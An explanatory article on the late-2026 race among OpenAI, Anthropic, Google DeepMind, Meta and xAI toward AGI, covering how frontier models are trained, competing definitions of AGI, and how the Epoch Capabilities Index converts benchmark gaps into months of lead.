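# The race to AGI among the leading US and UK laboratories: how close they are and how to tell

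## The laboratories and how they build frontier models

In the race to AGI, a handful of companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI differ enough to change the answer to how close any company is. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and its best general-purpose systems are called frontier models. Five laboratories draw most of the attention: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

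Frontier AI is developed mostly in English-speaking countries, and mainly in the United States. Four of the five laboratories are American, and the fifth, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but is owned by a Californian company. Canada contributed much of the underlying science, a lot of it from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, and its best-known developer, Cohere, sells language models to businesses. Australia has no frontier laboratory. Chinese developers also compete, and how far behind they are depends on the measure used.

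### How the rivalry began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the declared aim of solving intelligence, when most researchers avoided talk of AGI. Google bought the company in 2014, which worried people in Silicon Valley who did not want one corporation to own the technology. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if advanced AI was going to be developed anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. That December Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a non-profit with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others.

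Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after disagreements over the company's direction, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. They wanted to put safety first, but they also believed that useful safety research requires frontier models, so Anthropic had to build them.

The laboratories competed mostly through research papers until November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the contest drew public attention. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI the same year as the merger. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded partly out of distrust of an existing laboratory, so that distrust has added competitors to the race.

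### The competitors in December 2026

**OpenAI**, in San Francisco, says its aim is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A non-profit foundation controls the business, which is still privately held. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that OpenAI is preparing to list its shares next year. OpenAI released its newest models on 17 November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work.

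**Anthropic**, also in San Francisco, says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It went public in November 2026, in what Parekh calls the biggest flotation ever. Its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

**Google DeepMind** belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Hassabis still runs it. He has long described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Its current model family is Gemini 4, for which TecAdmin lists Argon in October, then Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November.

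**Meta**, the owner of Facebook, gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the unit's first model in April 2026. The announcement states the goal as "personal superintelligence", by which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, means a very capable assistant for each person. *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October. The newest release is Muse Ember, a smaller model for the repetitive parts of automated work, which Meta announced in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) on 9 November.

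Musk set up **xAI**, which makes the Grok models, with the stated aim of understanding the universe. SpaceX, another of his companies, bought it with shares in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*SpaceX уволила 60 разработчиков Grok Imagine, оставив ИИ-генератор почти без команды*, 2026). The unit became SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk renamed it SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*. Grok 4.7 came out in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), and Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November.

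Two of the smaller entrants have well-known founders. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said at the outset that they would sell nothing until they had built safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt existing models to their own purposes, which is a much smaller task than training a frontier model from scratch.

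The laboratories release new models often. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a count in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 44 models in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The number of releases is a poor measure of progress. Six of Google's 11 models are named Flash, which the company used for its lighter and faster models.

### From text to a released model

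A frontier model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training the model means finding good values for these numbers, and anyone with a copy of those values can run the model.

The first and usually longest stage is pretraining. Engineers cut an enormous quantity of text and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every position in the text the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then compares that forecast with the token that really follows and changes the weights slightly, so that the right token would have been more probable. The average error over T tokens is the loss:

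L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, L, and is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record of the loss in November, and Parekh read the values off the chart. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the logarithm is the natural one, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Even a small drop matters, because every model predicts the easy tokens well and the improvement comes from the hard ones. The curve was almost flat from late 2023 through 2025 and then dropped steeply in 2026. Pachocki concedes that the figures can't be used to rank companies, because each laboratory measures the loss on its own data, and that they don't measure what a model gains by reasoning before it answers.

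The most visible input to pretraining is compute, the industry's term for the arithmetic that a training run needs and, by extension, the chips and electricity that supply it. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations equals six times the number of active weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and doubling both the weights and the tokens would quadruple that number.

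A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so engineers train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When a computer can grade the attempts, for instance by running the model's code, the cycle can repeat millions of times without a human judge. Laboratories used this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* credits these models with a central part in the capability gains of the last two years.

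Musk gave a rare public account of a model partway through training when he described Grok 4.8 on 10 November. He wrote that pretraining was over, that the fine-tuning data had needed "a lot of cleanup" and that reinforcement learning was under way, with test results starting to climb, as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. His engineers had also been delayed by rewriting the software for reinforcement learning and for inference, the running of a finished model. He published no scores, so outsiders learned almost nothing about how good the model was.

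Employees next use the new model internally before customers get it, often during the later part of training. A laboratory can also use one model to make another. Meta trained the small Muse Ember with help from its much larger Muse Wonder Full, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). The chart that Parekh reproduces shows that OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss near 0.73, lower than that of any publicly available model. A laboratory's products therefore reflect a somewhat earlier stage of its progress, and outsiders seldom know how much earlier.

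Laboratories test what a model could do in the wrong hands and what it might do unasked. OpenAI grades its models by type of danger. A "high" grade means that a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "critical" means that it could open new ones. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report on the launch, says that in November OpenAI rated both models critical in cybersecurity and high in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a high rating for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, and released the models. OpenAI is grading models it wants to sell, which is a reason to look for outside tests.

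Laboratories can limit who uses a model and what they can do with it. Anthropic restricted an early version, Mythos Preview, to a small group from April. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the company then issued the successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to approved users, and Fable 5, the same model with limits on what users can do, went to everyone else. The 5.2 versions are divided in the same way. Ordinary subscribers and developers can use Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while Mythos goes mainly to organisations vetted for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences.

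In all these cases the weights stay on computers that the laboratory or its cloud partners control, and customers send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, by contrast, others can download the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. According to *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), from Letem světem Applem, a Czech site about Apple products, the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. This is consistent with the model's size, since at one byte per parameter the weights take up 816 gigabytes and the two computers have 1,024 gigabytes in total. Running a copy therefore takes much less hardware than training the model, which requires a data centre.

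### Agents and benchmarks

Most models of late 2026 are meant to work as agents. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. It chooses a step, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again until it completes the task or stops without finishing. xAI's Grok Bot has its own permanent cloud computer and keeps working after the user leaves. A single task can require many calls to the model, so agents need far more compute than chats do. According to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026), Musk wrote on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to its revenue.

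A model's performance depends a good deal on its harness, the software around it. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an experiment on 100 programming tasks in which better tools, context and feedback raised one model's success rate from 52.5% to 65.5% without changing its weights. Laboratories have moved people and money in this direction. In November, SpaceX dismissed 60 people who worked on its image and video generator, and in March, OpenAI gave up its video generator, Sora. Both companies now see their business in coding and agents.

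A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, used to compare models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Anthropic reported 66.4% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) points out that Opus ran at a higher effort setting than Astra. The comparison also came from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The 8.5-point gap therefore doesn't settle which model is better, even if both scores are accurate.

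### Whether it is a race

The companies behave like rivals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November. OpenAI cut the price of Astra by a fifth, to exactly what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, as Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. Musk called Opus 5.5 "a masterpiece" and in the same exchange predicted that Grok 5 would beat it within two or three months. Observers disagree about how many laboratories are in the race. Benaich, who invests in AI companies, saw three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), while Parekh seven weeks later saw only Anthropic and OpenAI.

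The laboratories also supply one another. SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok. Google sells access to Claude through its cloud business and owns part of Anthropic. Both companies can therefore profit from a competitor as well as from their own models.

The sharper dispute is over whether AGI is something a laboratory can reach first. When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he was right, the laboratories kept competing after one of them had reached AGI, and OpenAI itself released a better model eleven weeks later. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. In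 their view, no threshold of capability brings sudden economic or military consequences, because these depend on how people use the technology, and putting it to use takes time.

People who take the race seriously need not believe it has a finish line. Their concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that succeeds it. If that process became fast enough, a laboratory a few months ahead could keep extending its lead, so being first would matter at every stage. Benaich finds that AI already does part of the work of building AI, but writes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement of this kind without human involvement.

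## Deciding what would count as AGI

Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, while Benaich found that nobody had demonstrated sustained self-improvement without people. They can both be right because they were describing different achievements. Nobody can say how close the laboratories are without first choosing a definition of AGI. The available definitions differ on which people an AI must match, at which tasks, and whether it must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. AGI existed in 2023 by the loosest of these definitions, but no present system meets the strictest.

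### Economic targets

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not depend on how a system works inside, and wages and prices give a rough measure of what work is worth. It also concerns jobs, which matter to people outside the laboratories.

The wording is vague, though. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Much valuable work is physical, and software without a robot can't do it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) doubts that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. The paper also points out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, and that a company might hold back a capable system for legal or ethical reasons, so that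 its economic value is never realized. Automation also changes which work is valuable. Once a machine does a task for almost nothing, the price of that task falls and people shift to work the machine does badly.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a different economic target called transformative AI, which is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, however it works. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra defined it more precisely as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, in just under four years at 20%, and in less than three at 30%.

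This target reflects why people care about AGI, and a collection of narrow systems could meet it without any one of them resembling a human mind. It is much less useful for judging a laboratory today, because growth statistics are available only after the growth has happened, and Cotra's condition about profitable use describes an economy that nobody can observe in advance.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, replaced a single threshold for AGI with five levels. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To qualify for a level, a system must meet its standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and it may do better on some. The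 percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English for a test of English writing.

The older definitions of AGI fall at different levels of the scale. Morris and colleagues match the Charter's threshold to Exceptional AGI. They think Competent AGI best fits many other definitions, including that of DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper and described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. On the scale, those chatbots were only Emerging because they were unreliable at most of what they attempted.

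A system needs only the ability to do the work to qualify, so a laboratory could have AGI before it sold anything. But nobody has agreed on the list of tasks, and "most" means little without one. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also objected that the scale treats a system as either narrow or general. They proposed five levels of generality instead.

OpenAI has its own scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. Its levels are chatbots, reasoners that solve problems, agents that act, innovators that help to invent things, and organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) observed that the scheme made OpenAI look systematic about its progress. But the levels describe kinds of activity and don't specify how well a model must perform them. A model can contribute to an invention while still failing at routine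 office tasks, so OpenAI could claim a higher level before its models were reliable at the level below.

### Scores borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among smaller skills, and a total of 100 means AGI. The paper reports scores for two OpenAI models.

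| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

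The ten separate scores are more informative than the total. Reasoning and mathematics accounted for 13 of the 30 points gained, while neither model could store new experience and recall it days later. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that the total would hide. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would have given both models zero.

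Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. Their examples are specific to English, and people grade the tasks by hand, so two graders can reach different totals. More fundamentally, tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. A person who passes a short memory test usually copes with memory in daily life too, but a model may have practised on near-copies of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions to catch this.

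Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out Google DeepMind's more recent version of the idea in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their ten faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They want private test questions, an independent audit, and a human sample that takes the same tests under the same conditions. The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education, an easier standard than the skilled adults of *Levels of AGI*. A system would receive a percentile for each faculty but no overall score. So far this is only a plan, and the profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

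### Powerful AI and automated research

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It could use a computer the way a remote worker does and spend days or weeks on a task without help. Millions of copies could run at once, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

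This is a far higher bar than matching an educated adult, and it includes quantity as well as quality. Two laboratories with equally clever models would not be equally close if only one could run millions of copies. Amodei's picture helps explain why science and the economy might change quickly, but it is hard to test. No examination establishes that a model is smarter than a Nobel laureate, and a system could meet some of his conditions and miss others. Amodei, who runs a company that sells such models, wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential* after Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In it he considers powerful AI likely if the scaling laws, the observed pattern that more compute yields more capable models, hold for another year or two.

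Other targets lie inside AI research itself:

- An **automated coder** could take over all the programming at a laboratory and replace its whole coding staff, in the definition of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
- An **automated researcher** would also choose the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.
- **Full recursive self-improvement** needs no human contribution at all. Hendrycks and colleagues use the name "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development and produce markedly more advanced successors.

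Hendrycks and colleagues note that recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI. It could come first because a system might be superb at AI research but poor at following a film. It could come later because a system that matched a well-educated adult might still be unable to run a frontier laboratory's research, as most such adults are.

These milestones bear most directly on whether a leading laboratory could extend its lead. But outsiders depend on the laboratory to tell them when it has reached one, and partial measures are easy to mistake for the milestone itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* notes that the figure could mean lines of code written by AI or code in which AI had some part. Neither would amount to an automated coder, since the other 20% might be the difficult part. OpenAI's "automated research intern", announced in September,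 is a more modest milestone than an automated researcher. It handles well-defined tasks under human direction, and the company says people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue (Fortune, 2026).

### Who may declare AGI

No regulator or scientific body certifies AGI, so any company can announce it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main early backer, once held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering its models through the Azure cloud, but only until AGI arrived, according to *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese business report by 钛媒体. Under the early terms, OpenAI's board decided when that had happened, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

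The companies also reportedly considered a purely financial test, under which AGI would be an AI capable of generating $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such tests because products that aren't generally intelligent, such as the iPhone, can also generate billions.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified such a declaration. The panel made a self-serving declaration harder, but a large sum of money still depended on a term that the field had not defined.

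A second revision, on 27 April 2026, removed most of that pressure. OpenAI can now declare AGI without ending its payments to Microsoft. According to 钛媒体, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, regardless of technical progress, up to a fixed total. Press reports put that total at $38 billion, which neither company has confirmed.

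OpenAI still has other reasons to make the claim. It needs capital for computing and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and 钛媒体 argues that investors put their money into whichever company seems closest to AGI.

### The claims of 2026

OpenAI's leaders have changed their minds about the term more than once. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying the term was not useful, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. A year later he promised to deliver, before the end of 2026, a system he would call AGI.

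That promise appeared alongside a widely repeated estimate by Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) traces the figure to interviews in TIME, which published Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026) on 26 August. Infobae adds that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the remaining 20% consists of.

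Brockman had given almost the same figure in the spring. The Next Web reported that he considered AGI "70-80% there" by his personal definition, a separate claim from the one about code. A short item on techyes, *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026), quotes him saying the models were capable but "not fully connected to the world". If that missing connection accounts for the remaining 20 percent, much of the work left is installing software and reorganising offices. Chen may have meant something else, so the two figures can't be compared to measure OpenAI's progress between spring and August.

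Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on the day the TIME article appeared. He told investors that AGI had already arrived for many tasks, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese technology report. That qualification drops the generality that separates AGI from other AI. Nvidia also announced a perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a new harness. François Chollet, who created the test, replied that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration games, not the benchmark.

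Brockman made his claim about GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. 钛媒体 reports that Altman then played it down, calling the declaration of AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with a neutral harness and gave it 62.7%, compared with the 99.9% OpenAI advertised. It said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently outside the training data, and a high score on one set of games cannot establish that ability.

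The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, also disputed that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September. Marcus has long asked that AGI be about as resourceful and reliable as a person. In 2022 he proposed five tests, which Morris and colleagues list: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The cooking test requires a robot, so no model that works only on a computer could pass all five. Morris and colleagues add that even passing them all might not be enough.

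People also disagree about whether language models can lead to AGI. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about text models was over and that they would reach AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that language models cannot get there and that AI will need models of how the world behaves. Two people who define AGI the same way can therefore disagree about how close it is if one of them thinks current methods cannot reach it.

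### Four definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because the September claims concerned it, although its successor GPT-6.2 may do better.

Astra is AGI by the standard of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who asked for breadth. It writes, programs, does mathematics and operates ordinary software. Infobae describes a demonstration in which 16 agents divided up a research-level mathematical problem and assembled a possible proof. But the chatbots of 2023 already met this standard, so it can't be used to measure what the laboratories have achieved since.

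There isn't enough evidence to say whether Astra is a Competent AGI. It may well beat the median skilled adult at programming and mathematics, but a Competent AGI must do the same at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Burnell and colleagues found no adequate tests for several of the faculties involved.

OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Fortune reported in September, using OpenAI's own figures, that more than half of the successful tasks that took the company's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Those figures cover agents in OpenAI's research department, which uses them unusually heavily, and don't isolate Astra. The frequent interventions still weigh against calling the agents highly autonomous, and most economically valuable work is done in places where experts have given AI much less help.

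Astra probably does not qualify as AGI on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it lacks long-term memory. They published no score for Astra, but its weights do not change as customers use it, and without long-term storage it could score at most 90. Software around the model can save notes and feed them back later, which would let it pass some of the memory tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such arrangements as workarounds that conceal a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. Graders could therefore reach a different verdict on Astra, without any change to the model, if they counted its notes as memory.

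## Measuring how far apart the laboratories are

Comparing two laboratories requires a scale on which both laboratories' models have a score and a record of how fast the best score has risen, but not a definition of AGI. A gap in points can then be converted into a lead in months, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current score.

The forward-looking gap, as the newsletter writer scaling01 calls it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is the time a follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. Published figures usually measure this one because it requires no forecast. The two gaps are equal if the follower improves from its current level to the leader's as fast as the leader did. A follower short of computing power may take longer, while one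 that can copy a proven method may take less time.

### Turning scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale built for this purpose by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A single benchmark is useful only for a while. At first every model fails it, and within a few years, often within months, every good model passes. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. For a model m and a benchmark b,

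score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steeper when the tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues use WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, as their reference and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a small difference. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, they would score 1.5% and 50%.

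The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate 255 numbers: an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The fitting program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and real scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The abilities of two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took both tests.

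The data alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues therefore need the reference benchmark to fix the scale. For its public index, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

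Dates play no part in the fit, yet the best models' abilities rose almost in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. That is about 13 points on the public scale. A more recent estimate by Epoch AI is 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and an earlier one was about 15. The conversion is then

lead in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) / (frontier's gain in points per year)

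In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. That two-point gap equals 1.6 months of progress at 15 points a year, or 1.7 months at 14.

A lead that small is well within the margin of error. Epoch publishes a range for each score that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and for the best models of summer 2026 that range extends about three points either way. Claude Fable 5's range is 159.3 to 165.8. If the errors in two such models' scores were independent, the gap between them would be uncertain by about four points, or three and a half months. The errors are not fully independent, because the scores are based on many of the same tests, so the real uncertainty may be smaller.

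The scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. One edition put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, and a later one put GPT-5.2 ahead by a quarter of a point, although neither model had changed. Epoch also added to the index seven of the benchmarks it began tracking around the start of July 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number cannot capture what a model can do. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's models tended to do the reverse. The September comparison has the same problem. GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record in mathematics, but it scored 164 on Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI was nearly two months ahead overall but, if software scores rise at about the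 same rate as the general index, two and a half months behind in programming. Programming may matter more to a laboratory that wants to automate its own research. But Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a score in a single field, compared with four for the general index, so the specialised scores can be based on very little evidence.

Google DeepMind paid for the study by Ho and colleagues and employs two of its five authors. The code is public, so the other laboratories can check whether the method favours Google.

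### The leaders in November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since drawn level. Parekh gives GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 the same ECI score, about 174. Because the scores are rounded, one laboratory could still lead by up to a point, or a little under a month.

OpenAI's best score rose from 166 to 174 in the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At the longer-run rate of 14 points a year, that gain would have taken seven months. At the autumn's pace, a point would be worth nine days instead of 26, and every gap in months would shrink by nearly two-thirds. But two releases are too few to establish a trend, and part of the jump may come from refitting the index. The longer-run rate is safer for converting points into months, though it may overstate how long a follower would need to catch up today.

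Parekh's scoreboard covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so other tests are needed to place Google. Anthropic's own figures, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, put Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2% on a programming benchmark and Fable 5.2 at 69.9%. Carbon led on a test of business workflows, with 53.9% to 51.4%. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, released nine days after Fable 5.2, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Neon is behind Fable 5.2 and others on the GDPx benchmark. These mixed results suggest that Google is close to the other two, but they can't be converted into a lag in months because the tests have no common scale and no known yearly gain. On the ECI, a Gemini model would lag by about 26 days for each point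 it scored below 174.

### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and gives the median time in the lead as about seven weeks.

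Those figures are for individual models, and a company can lead for much longer by releasing a new model that beats its old one. In Epoch AI's table, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, a new OpenAI model overtook an older one. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories by the time the top score reached 174. OpenAI had the best public score from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, except for 39 days when Google led with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Fable 5 then took the lead from OpenAI.

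Most of OpenAI's margins were small enough to be measurement error. For example, on 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0, a gap equivalent to one month of progress. OpenAI also had more chances to come first because it sold some models in both a standard version and a more expensive "Pro" version, and five of its record-holders were Pro versions. Even so, being slightly ahead for most of 21 months is better evidence of a real lead than any one of those margins.

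### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index that news reports cite more often than the ECI. The index combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. The score is useful for choosing among current models, but it is a poor measure of one laboratory's lead over another because the company keeps changing which tests the index includes.

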